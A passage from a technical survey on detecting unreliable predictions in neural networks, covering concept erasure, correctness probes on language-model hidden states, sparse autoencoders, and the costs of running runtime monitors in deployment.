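In the earlier example, z = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), so w · z is 1.1 and |w|² is 0.89. Erasing the detector's direction gives z′ = (1.01, −1.37, 0.99), and w · z′ is zero. After this step the detector gives every picture the same score. A new detector might still find the concept in another direction, so the program fits one, erases its direction too, and repeats until no linear detector does better than always giving the most common answer.

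Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words. For comparison, they also erased the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasing | Word prediction, original | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
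| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases start, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to establish much. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, another language model, after removing the components most needed to predict each property.

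The result for phrases depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these runs. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions, so BERT does seem to use phrase boundaries a little. Erasure experiments only test whether a network uses a concept under the conditions of the experiment.

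An erasure test can also give the wrong answer if the detector is misaligned. Suppose the wheel detector has learned to detect roads, and the network labels trucks partly by the road. Erasing the detector's direction lowers the truck score, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the network uses wheels. Elazar and colleagues guard against this by supplying the true labels of the erased property and retraining the layers that follow. When they erased the grammatical links between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which shows that the procedure had erased other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two erasure methods that should remove the target more precisely.

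*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes activation patching as a complementary test that swaps information instead of erasing it. A program could copy the wheel component of a truck's representation into a husky's and see whether the prediction shifts towards "truck". This tests whether the component is enough to change the prediction, while erasure tests whether the prediction gets worse without it.

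### Dividing a layer among correlated concepts

Erasing one concept at a time works poorly when many concepts are correlated. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, after accounting for the other labelled concepts and the correct answer.

The method finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair and finds the next one, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. It then divides the variance of each pair among the concepts in order of their weight in the mix, so the concept with the largest weight also gets the variance it shares with the others. The method reports the variance that no concept explains as a separate share.

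Suppose one component of a layer follows roads exactly, and roads and wheels have a correlation of 0.8 in the test photographs. Wheels alone would explain 0.8², or 64%, of the component's variance. If roads come first in the order, the method attributes all the variance to roads and none to wheels, but if nobody labelled the roads, it attributes 64% to wheels. The method can therefore reveal a road detector only if somebody thought to label roads.

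Rane and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on skin photographs after pasting the outline of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma pictures. As the share of altered melanoma pictures rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's share of the explained variance in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also tested the network trained without the lens, using pictures in which lens and melanoma were correlated. Linear probes attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. The network's early layers encoded the lens, but its later layers filtered it out. A detector on an early layer could therefore have reported the lens accurately even though the lens had almost no effect on the prediction.

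Two networks trained on brain scans provided less controlled tests. One, a 3D ResNet-18, identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the network was retrained on a subset of the data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, although the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

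The other network predicted people's age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and left about 22% unexplained, so it found no substantial shortcut among the 30 labelled concepts. Linear probes ranked employment status and sex highly, but separate statistical tests found no dependence on either once age was known.

ICON needs only activations and a few hundred labelled examples, so it works on a frozen network. However, it measures association, and a layer's activations can vary with a concept that the head doesn't use. The split between concepts also depends on a convention, because one of two similar concepts can get everything they share if its weight is slightly larger. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests. The results describe the network as a whole, so they can help in choosing concepts for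 a check but can't identify a single prediction as unreliable.

### Heads that work with only one detector

The concept scores in a bottleneck affect the prediction, but they may not measure the concepts they are named after. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested this by training five bottleneck models from different starting points and giving each model's head the concept scores from another model.

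On pictures of coloured shapes in five classes, swapping in another model's head did not lower accuracy when training gave the concept labels full weight. When the researchers cut that weight to a hundredth, each model still classified 99.6% of the pictures correctly with its own head, but only 20.5% with another model's head, which is about chance. The concept scores matched the true labels 51.6% of the time. Each detector and its head had learned to use the scores in their own way, so that the score called "red", for example, might help to indicate a square.

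The failure appeared only in this artificial task with weak concept labels. On photographs of 200 bird species with full supervision for 112 concepts, swapping lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 70.2%.

No such code can develop between attached detectors and the network's head, because the head never receives the detectors' scores. A similar problem could arise in a check that learns its rule from detector scores, as Hu and colleagues' heatmap check does. That check's summaries may depend on quirks of the detectors used to build them, so an engineer who refits the detectors should rebuild the summaries too.

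Correlations in the concept labels affect both designs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Swapping would not reveal this fault, because every detector could learn the background instead of the wings, and every head would then work with the other detectors' scores.

They also found that disagreement between the models was a sign of error. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs", and the model predicted the wrong species. But each of these detectors had its own encoder, and detectors that share one frozen encoder will probably disagree less often.

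### Which claims a reliability check needs

A correlation may be enough, because a check only has to separate right predictions from wrong ones. People use softmax confidence, which has no named meaning, because it does this on labelled examples. The class-pair concepts can only be justified in this way, since many of them have no human meaning to align with.

Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs "truck" and 100 of those labels are wrong. A road appears in 95% of the real trucks' photographs and in 30% of the others. A detector that was meant to detect wheels but learned roads instead would flag the photographs without a road, which are 70 of the errors and 45 of the real trucks. A detector that does measure wheels might flag 60 errors and 45 real trucks, so the road detector is slightly better on these photographs. But if the system is moved to a quarry where only 40% of the trucks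 are on a road, the road detector will flag the other 60% of real trucks.

| Detector and site | Errors flagged | Real trucks flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, original site | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Road, quarry | 70 | 540 | 11% |
| Wheels, original site | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Wheels, quarry | 60 | 45 | 57% |

The wheel figures assume that wheels are just as easy to detect at the quarry, but dust or mud could make them harder to detect. There is still a reason to expect the wheel rule to hold there, since trucks at the quarry have wheels, but there is no comparable reason to expect the road rule to hold.

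Even at the original site, when the network labels a husky "truck" because of the road, the road detector accepts the prediction. When the detector does raise an alarm, its message is misleading, and a reviewer who reads "no wheels" but sees a truck with six wheels will soon stop trusting the check.

If the meaning of the score doesn't matter, a monitor trained directly on the network's failures, like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, is a more natural choice. A concept check's rule comes from knowledge about trucks, so it needs no collection of failures, but this advantage depends on alignment. A correlation may be good enough if the pictures keep coming from one source and someone regularly compares the flags with the true labels.

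A check can most easily do without evidence that the network uses the concept. A wheel detector can catch a head error even if the head ignores wheels, and an attack that changes only the features the head relies on may leave an ignored concept intact. An engineer does need evidence of use to explain why the network was wrong or to decide how to repair it. When the network predicts "truck", a low wheel score is a reason to look at the picture, but it doesn't show that the network would have chosen another label if it had relied on the wheels.

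## Detectors on the hidden states of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the prediction to check is a whole answer, such as the name of a capital city, rather than a class label. Otherwise, engineers attach detectors as they do for image classifiers.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Each layer of a language model computes one vector, called a hidden state, for each token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 28 layers, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. A 20-token answer has 560 hidden states, and a simple detector uses just one of them.

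A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. A detector on the last token of the question can estimate how likely the model is to succeed, but its score can't reflect what the model then writes. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, this detector gives both answers the same score, while a detector on the answer's tokens can distinguish between them.

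Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted a separate detector at every layer and token position. The detectors were fairly accurate right after the question, became less accurate as the answer went on, and were most accurate at the "exact answer tokens". These are the tokens that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Middle and late layers usually worked best.

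Programs usually find those tokens by asking another language model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o located them with 96.62% accuracy. Another option is to average the hidden states over the whole response. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this to detect claims that a source passage doesn't support. It leaves the tokens of the passage and the question out of the average because supported and unsupported responses share them.

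### Labelling answers and fitting the detector

To get training labels, an engineer gives the model questions with known answers and marks each reply right or wrong. The labels apply only to that model, because another model will get different questions right.

Comparing words is a crude way to grade answers, since a right answer can be phrased in many ways. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors trained on labels from a word-overlap score, a model that scores factual consistency, and a language model acting as judge. Detectors trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. All the detectors were tested against the same labels, but if those labels came from the judge, the comparison favoured the detectors trained on its labels.

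Researchers testing a detector also have to decide how to count refusals. Orgad and colleagues left them out, while Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in *No Answer Needed*. Their detector gave these replies some of its lowest scores, so including them probably raised its AUROC. That increase would be of little use to users, who can already see that the model hasn't answered.

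The detector is usually the same logistic regression as before. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the difference of averages instead:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong, score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and μ is the point halfway between them. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (1.0, 0.4) for right answers and (0.2, 1.0) for wrong ones. Then w is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1, and μ is (0.6, 0.7). A new hidden state of (1.1, 0.5) scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which puts it on the side of the right answers.

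These detectors need few labeled examples. Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 examples, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed 2,560 to match a detector fitted on 48,540. More flexible detectors perform little better than linear ones. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUROC of a small neural network was within 0.01 of a linear detector's in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Srey and colleagues found that larger detectors generally did worse on new datasets.

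### Detecting correctness or detecting a concept

A correctness detector directly estimates how reliable an answer is, so the check needs a threshold but no rule. It is the counterpart of the monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on an object detector's failures. Both have the drawback that someone must first collect failures.

A concept detector reports a property of the input instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) fits detectors for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered. Using such a detector to check an answer requires a rule that links the two, for instance that the model should decline an unanswerable question. If the model gives a date when the passage contains none, the answer breaks the rule, and the flag shows the reviewer what is wrong, which a low correctness score would not. The rule does not catch wrong answers to answerable questions.

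### Comparison with the model's own confidence

A language model already produces two kinds of confidence. It assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so a program can use the average or lowest probability among the tokens in the answer. The program can also ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, or ask whether its answer is true and use the probability the model assigns to "true", a method called P(True).

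In a long answer, a low token probability may reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact. Using only the probabilities of the exact answer tokens reduces this problem, so the fairest comparison uses those tokens for every method. The table shows AUROC values from Orgad and colleagues for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to the right person.

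| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Detector, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Detector, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
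| Detector, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The detector on the exact answer did best in every column, but its lead over the lowest token score ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. Part of the lead depends on reading the right token. A detector on the last token did worse than the token scores on TriviaQA with Mistral and on maths with Llama 3.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions and compared detectors with the average probability of the answer's tokens. The token probabilities did better than the detectors in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The AUROC was 0.752 for the probabilities and 0.671 for the detector on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.761 and 0.660 on Pythia-6.9B.

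The detectors were at a disadvantage in that test because they read only the end of the question and the first few tokens of the response, regardless of where the exact answer was, and each was fitted on about 400 questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got 0.758 for the same Qwen model on TriviaQA from the question alone, though with different prompts and far more training questions. A detector can therefore probably do better than 0.671. The result still matters to anyone with limited resources, because token probabilities need no labels or fitting.

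In the broadest recent comparison, Srey and colleagues tested 19 kinds of signal on five models and seven datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear detectors on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat. Adding token probabilities to the hidden states reliably improved these detectors. The two sources carry partly different information, so a program with access to both should probably combine them.

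### Predicting success from the question alone

A detector that reads the last token of the question is somewhat less accurate, but it can warn the program before the model has written anything. The program could then send the question to a stronger model or to a person.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted each detector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. As baselines, they used the confidence that the model outputs when asked for it and a classifier whose only input was the text of the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the published AUROC values averaged over the six models.

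| Test questions | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier did slightly better than the detector, so the wording and topic of a trivia question are enough to predict most of what the detector finds. The detector did much better than the classifier on new kinds of factual questions. The detector and both baselines failed on GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning.

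The paper overstates how consistent the detector's lead was. It claims a lead of 28 to 39 points over the best baseline on simple arithmetic, but the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.913 there, compared with 0.835 for the detector. For Qwen, the text-only classifier did better than the detector on Olympic medals. The study also doesn't compare the detector with the token probabilities of the finished answers, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the detector loses by warning early.

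Detectors fitted on maths problems can predict a model's success on maths. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values of 0.68 to 0.85 for three Qwen models, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for a classifier based on the words in the question. On programming problems the gap was sometimes smaller or reversed. For one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word-based classifier scored 0.83 and the linear detector 0.81. The paper reports no comparison with token probabilities or stated confidence.

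When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the model solved 92.0% of maths problems instead of 86.6%, but the detector's forecasts got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that more of what decides the answer happens after the model has read the question. A detector can instead be applied during the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) fits detectors to the intermediate answers within a model's reasoning, reports well-calibrated scores, and uses them to stop the reasoning once an answer is likely to be correct.

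### Moving a detector to another task

Orgad and colleagues fitted a detector on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They recorded either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so no score could fall below 0.5. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.4, which tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, was recorded as 0.6. The fact that most of the scores were above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the detectors transfer to other datasets.

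In their other, more useful comparison, they subtracted the AUROC of the lowest token score from the detector's AUROC. The detector gave little or no gain on most pairs of datasets. The exceptions were pairs whose tasks need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern on seven datasets. Detectors for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's questions, while those for biology and maths mostly didn't transfer. The cosine similarity between detectors' weights was above 0.7 for one pair of general-knowledge sets but below 0.5 for most pairs. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which covers five models and three tasks, no pair had a similarity above 0.31.

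Low similarity is weaker evidence than failed transfer, because even two detectors fitted for the same concept can have quite different weights, as the image experiments showed. In Azizian and colleagues' data, similarity explained 35% of the variation in how much accuracy a detector lost on a new task. This correlation doesn't support their statement that the differing directions cause the loss.

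Training a detector on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. A detector trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. When the mixture included the target task, the detector did only slightly worse than a dedicated one. An engineer who knows what questions the model will get should therefore label some of them.

*FLaG* (2026) reports better transfer, with its detectors losing little accuracy between question-answering datasets, even when the answer formats differ. Transfer also seems to depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), detectors for a Llama model beat the majority guess by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. Detectors for a Gemma model had the largest lead on the dataset they were trained on, but on other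 datasets they did worse than the majority guess on average.

Srey and colleagues found that detectors built on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage on new datasets, while detectors built on the model's highest token probabilities, or on how much its layers differ from each other, kept more of their accuracy. They then trained detectors on short benchmark questions and applied them to single claims in longer texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. The best detectors gave a useful signal without any labels from the new setting, but some performed close to chance. With Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training, such as token probabilities, were often as good or better.

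### Errors that the model is sure of

A model's judgement of its own answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a detector trained to detect correctness may learn to detect the model's judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting cases in which they conflict. When the model was confident and mistaken, conventional detectors often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. For example, if a model confidently judges Sydney to be the capital of Australia, such a detector may score "Sydney" above "Canberra".

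The same problem arises with the husky whose representation looks like a truck's. Training the detector on more ordinary questions won't help much, because the model's judgement of its own answer matches the answer's actual correctness on most of them. Lu also found that the direction tied to self-judgement transferred to other benchmarks, so good transfer doesn't show that a detector measures correctness.

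*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes made-up answers unconnected to what the model has stored about the subject from wrong answers based on a familiar association, such as naming the city where a person became famous instead of their birthplace. Detectors were significantly better at catching the unconnected kind. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when they asked each model every question 30 times. Their detectors could identify questions that drew many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) but were much worse at identifying questions that kept drawing the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

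Token probabilities and stated confidence are likely to miss these errors too, since the model gives the same answer with high confidence. These are the errors most likely to mislead a user, and a detector helps least with them.

### Candidate concepts from sparse autoencoders

Fitting a concept detector normally requires someone to name the concept and label examples. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidates without labels. It is a small network that expresses each hidden state h as a combination of a few items from a very large list. In its basic form,

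a = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Da + d

E and D are tables of weights, b and d are vectors of constants, and the maximum applies to each number separately. Each item on the list is called a latent, and the vector a holds one activation for each latent. Training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h while penalizing the total activation, so that most latents have zero activation for any given token. Another language model can then describe a latent, for example as "mentions of living rooms", based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

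In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) build a detector from latents. They take a labelled set of texts, find the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and fit a logistic regression to those latents alone. One might expect this to work well with little data, because the detector uses meaningful features instead of thousands of arbitrary numbers.

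One study tested latent-based detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, mainly with the model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with the latent-based detectors added. When data was plentiful and balanced, they chose a latent-based detector for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

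Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the labels. The latent-based detectors still had no advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, plain logistic regression on the hidden states did better than the latent-based detectors.

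Readable latents can still help with inspecting a detector. One detector for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could give many of the same insights into faulty datasets.

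Most of these tasks concern properties of a text, so they don't test whether latents can flag a model's unreliable answers, and comparing the latents with token probabilities or stated confidence would make little sense. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe earlier work that comes closer, which found latents in small Gemma models that separate questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and related directions that affect whether the model declines to answer. If a latent tracks whether the model recognizes the person in a question, a program could flag any exact birth year given for someone the model doesn't recognize. That would be a concept check with a readable rule, but it would need testing against the token probabilities, which may already be low for such an answer.

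## Running such a check on a model already in use

Most of the experiments described so far used stored images or questions with known answers. Once a model is in use, the check has to score each prediction as it arrives, before anyone knows the right answer, and someone has to handle the predictions it flags.

### What the operator needs

The check needs access to the network's internal activations. An operator who has the weights can use a forward hook, a few lines of code that copy a layer's output each time the network runs. A company that uses a model through a hosted interface usually can't do this, because most interfaces return only the answer and sometimes its probabilities. The company would have to ask the provider to run the detectors, or use a different check that reads only inputs and outputs.

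Named concepts also need labelled examples. Ten concepts with 500 pictures each, at ten seconds per label, would take about 14 hours.

The operator also needs examples of the network's errors to measure how many the check catches, and a good network makes few. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, someone has to label about 10,000 predictions to find 100 errors, which takes 28 hours at the same speed. If the check catches 42 of those 100, the true share of errors it catches could still plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52%. User complaints are an easier source of errors, but they include only the errors users noticed.

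Finally, the program needs an action to take when the check flags a prediction. It can send the case to a person, try a slower and more accurate model, withhold the answer or bring a machine to a safe stop. Sending the case to a person works for a queue of X-rays, which can wait for a doctor, but not for a car that may have to brake right away.

### Computing and storage

The detectors need very little memory or computation. The 45 detectors for ResNet18 take up 92 kilobytes and need about 23,000 multiplications per picture, compared with roughly 1.8 billion for the network itself on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

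Storage matters more if the operator keeps activations for later investigation. The table assumes a million predictions a day and four bytes per number. The last row is for the layer that *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) reads from a large CLIP model.

| Kept for each prediction | Numbers | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| 45 concept scores | 45 | 0.18 GB |
| ResNet18, pooled representation | 512 | 2 GB |
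| ResNet18, last grid before pooling | 25,088 | 100 GB |
| CLIP, one layer with all tokens | 263,168 | 1,050 GB |

Gopinath and colleagues took 262 seconds to extract that CLIP layer's activations for 497 pictures, or about half a second each. Most of this time would not be extra in a live system, because the network computes those activations anyway.

### When errors are rare

The check by Nanda and colleagues flagged about 42% of the errors and 4.9% of the correct predictions on CIFAR-10. Their network was wrong 11% of the time. The table applies the same two rates to better networks, for every 10,000 predictions. (The false alarms use the unrounded rate of 4.86%.)

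| Error rate | Errors | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,100 | 462 | 433 | 52% |
| 5% | 500 | 210 | 462 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 42 | 481 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 486 | 0.9% |

With 100 errors, the check raises 523 flags, and only 42 of them are real. The check is no worse than before, but there are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct predictions to flag by mistake. If e is the error rate, r the share of errors flagged and f the share of correct predictions flagged, then

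share of flags that are errors = re / (re + f(1 − e))

At an error rate of 1%, f would have to fall to 0.42%, less than a tenth of its present value, for half of the flags to mark actual errors. A threshold that raises fewer flags also catches fewer errors, so in practice f would have to be even lower.

The two rates will probably change on a better network. Its representation should separate the classes more cleanly, which would reduce false alarms. But its remaining errors may be on images that the concept detectors also get wrong. The body-part rule, for instance, separated faulty images from sound ones better on the weaker of the two object detectors.

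Reviewing the flags is likely to be the largest cost. At 30 seconds per flag, 523 flags take over four hours. A system that makes a million predictions a day would need about 55 full-time reviewers, who would spend 92% of their time on predictions that were right.

A strong model therefore needs its own threshold. The operator can base it on the number of flags that reviewers can handle. If they can handle 50 in every 10,000 predictions, the program ranks a recent batch of 10,000 by how strongly the concepts conflict with the prediction and sets the threshold at the fiftieth score, which requires no labels. The operator can then check how many of the labelled errors this threshold would catch.

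The operator can also weigh the effort of reviewing a case against the harm of missing an error. With 523 flags for 42 errors, reviewers look at about 12 cases for each error they find. This average can mislead, because flags near the threshold are usually less likely to be actual errors. If a looser threshold adds 100 flags but catches only two more errors, reviewers look at 50 more cases for each extra error.

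### After a model update

A new version of a network can give the same answers and still make every detector useless. In the earlier worked example, the representation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) gave the wheel detector a score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65. Suppose the supplier retrains the network, and the new version computes the same three numbers with the first two swapped. The new head's weights match this order, so the class prediction is the same. The old detector still applies its weights in the old order, so its score drops to −0.9, a probability of 0.29, and it now reports no wheels.

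Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* that a monitor built for one network has to be adapted each time the network is updated, which can be costly and error-prone. The adapted monitor should also be tested again, because good results with one model and one application don't guarantee similar results with another, as Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) warn in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*.

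Activations stored from the old version of the network are of no use for the new one, so the operator should keep the labelled pictures as well. After an update, a program runs the pictures through the new network, refits the detectors and resets the threshold. It also needs a record of the new version's errors, because the update may have corrected many of the old ones. It can get this from the same labelled test pictures, unless the supplier used them for training.

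Smaller changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or resizing the pictures differently, can also shift the scores. Saving the concept scores for a few hundred fixed pictures, then recomputing and comparing them after every software change, would reveal such shifts.

### When the data change

Data from a new source, such as pictures taken in fog, can degrade the network and its detectors together, because both depend on the same encoder.

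Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 16 network designs on each of three collections of skin photographs taken with different imaging systems, 48 networks in all, and used a fourth collection to fit detectors for eight clinical signs, such as irregular streaks. On held-out pictures from that collection, the detectors had an average F1 score of 0.705, compared with about 0.51 for detectors fitted to random labels.

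They next computed TCAV scores, which measure how often a nudge towards a concept raises a class's score, on each of the three collections. After they combined the scores for related concepts, the medians differed between collections by only 0.022 on average, but by as much as 0.238 for a single network. They conclude that such shifts have little effect on concept knowledge.

Stable TCAV scores don't show that the detectors stay accurate. The three collections have no concept labels, so nobody could test whether a detector found streaks in the right pictures. The scores may also be stable because of how TCAV calculates them. It multiplies the detector's direction by the gradient of the head. If the head is a single linear layer, this gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can't change with the data. Schwinghammer and colleagues read a layer just after the last convolutional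 one, with little of the network left after it, so this probably explains some of the stability.

Direct tests are less reassuring. Ordinary logistic detectors did little better than guessing when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the image backgrounds. Keser and colleagues measured how well a concept bottleneck model recognized people and cars in corrupted test pictures. The model's concepts were ten parts, such as arms and wheels. The researchers also tested a version whose first layer detects edges and is designed to ignore colour and lighting.

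| Test pictures | People, ordinary | People, edge layer | Cars, ordinary | Cars, edge layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Blur | 35.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| Noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

The ordinary model's accuracy for people was between 33% and 36% for all nine kinds of corruption. Oddly, changes as different as fog and brighter light had almost the same effect, and the paper doesn't explain why. The figures are for classes, so they are only indirect evidence that the part scores got worse. The edge layer helped a lot, but an operator can't put one in front of a frozen network without changing its predictions.

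An operator can watch for shifts in the data, without needing labels, by tracking the share of predictions that the check flags. If the share is normally 5.2%, chance will rarely move it by more than half a percentage point in a batch of 10,000, so a rise to 7% is a reason to investigate. A steady share doesn't prove that the predictions are still reliable, because the network and the detectors may be making the same new mistakes. To find those mistakes, someone has to label a random sample of the predictions that passed the check.

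### Monitors that use no concepts

Several other methods leave the network unchanged and look for signs of an unreliable prediction without checking what the picture contains. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early one, a monitor for networks whose neurons are either active or at zero. A program runs the training images through the network and records which neurons in a late layer are active for each correctly classified image. This gives each class a set of activation patterns. The monitor flags a new prediction if its pattern isn't in the set for the predicted class.

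Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. With γ = 1, the recorded pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. The method stores the sets of patterns in a compact form that works for up to about 200 neurons. In larger layers, it can monitor just the neurons that most influence the class.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network was 98.8% accurate, so the results also illustrate the choice of a threshold for a strong model. The published percentages correspond to these counts for 10,000 images with 119 errors:

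| γ | Flags | Errors flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 11% | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 32% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues report that in a test on traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop sign, 54.5% of the flagged predictions were wrong. This is weak evidence, because all the percentages in that test fit a set of 240 images, in which 54.5% would be six errors among 11 flags. They also argue that the monitor would be easier to certify than a statistical one, because a flagged pattern is certain to be new. But a new pattern doesn't always mean an error, and even at γ = 2, the network had labelled two thirds of the flagged digits correctly.

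Prophecy fits a decision tree that separates the network's correct predictions from its incorrect ones by comparing individual activations with thresholds. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. For a new input, the tool outputs "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) was the first to use Prophecy to judge reliability, and compared it with two similar tools, SelfChecker and DeepInfer.

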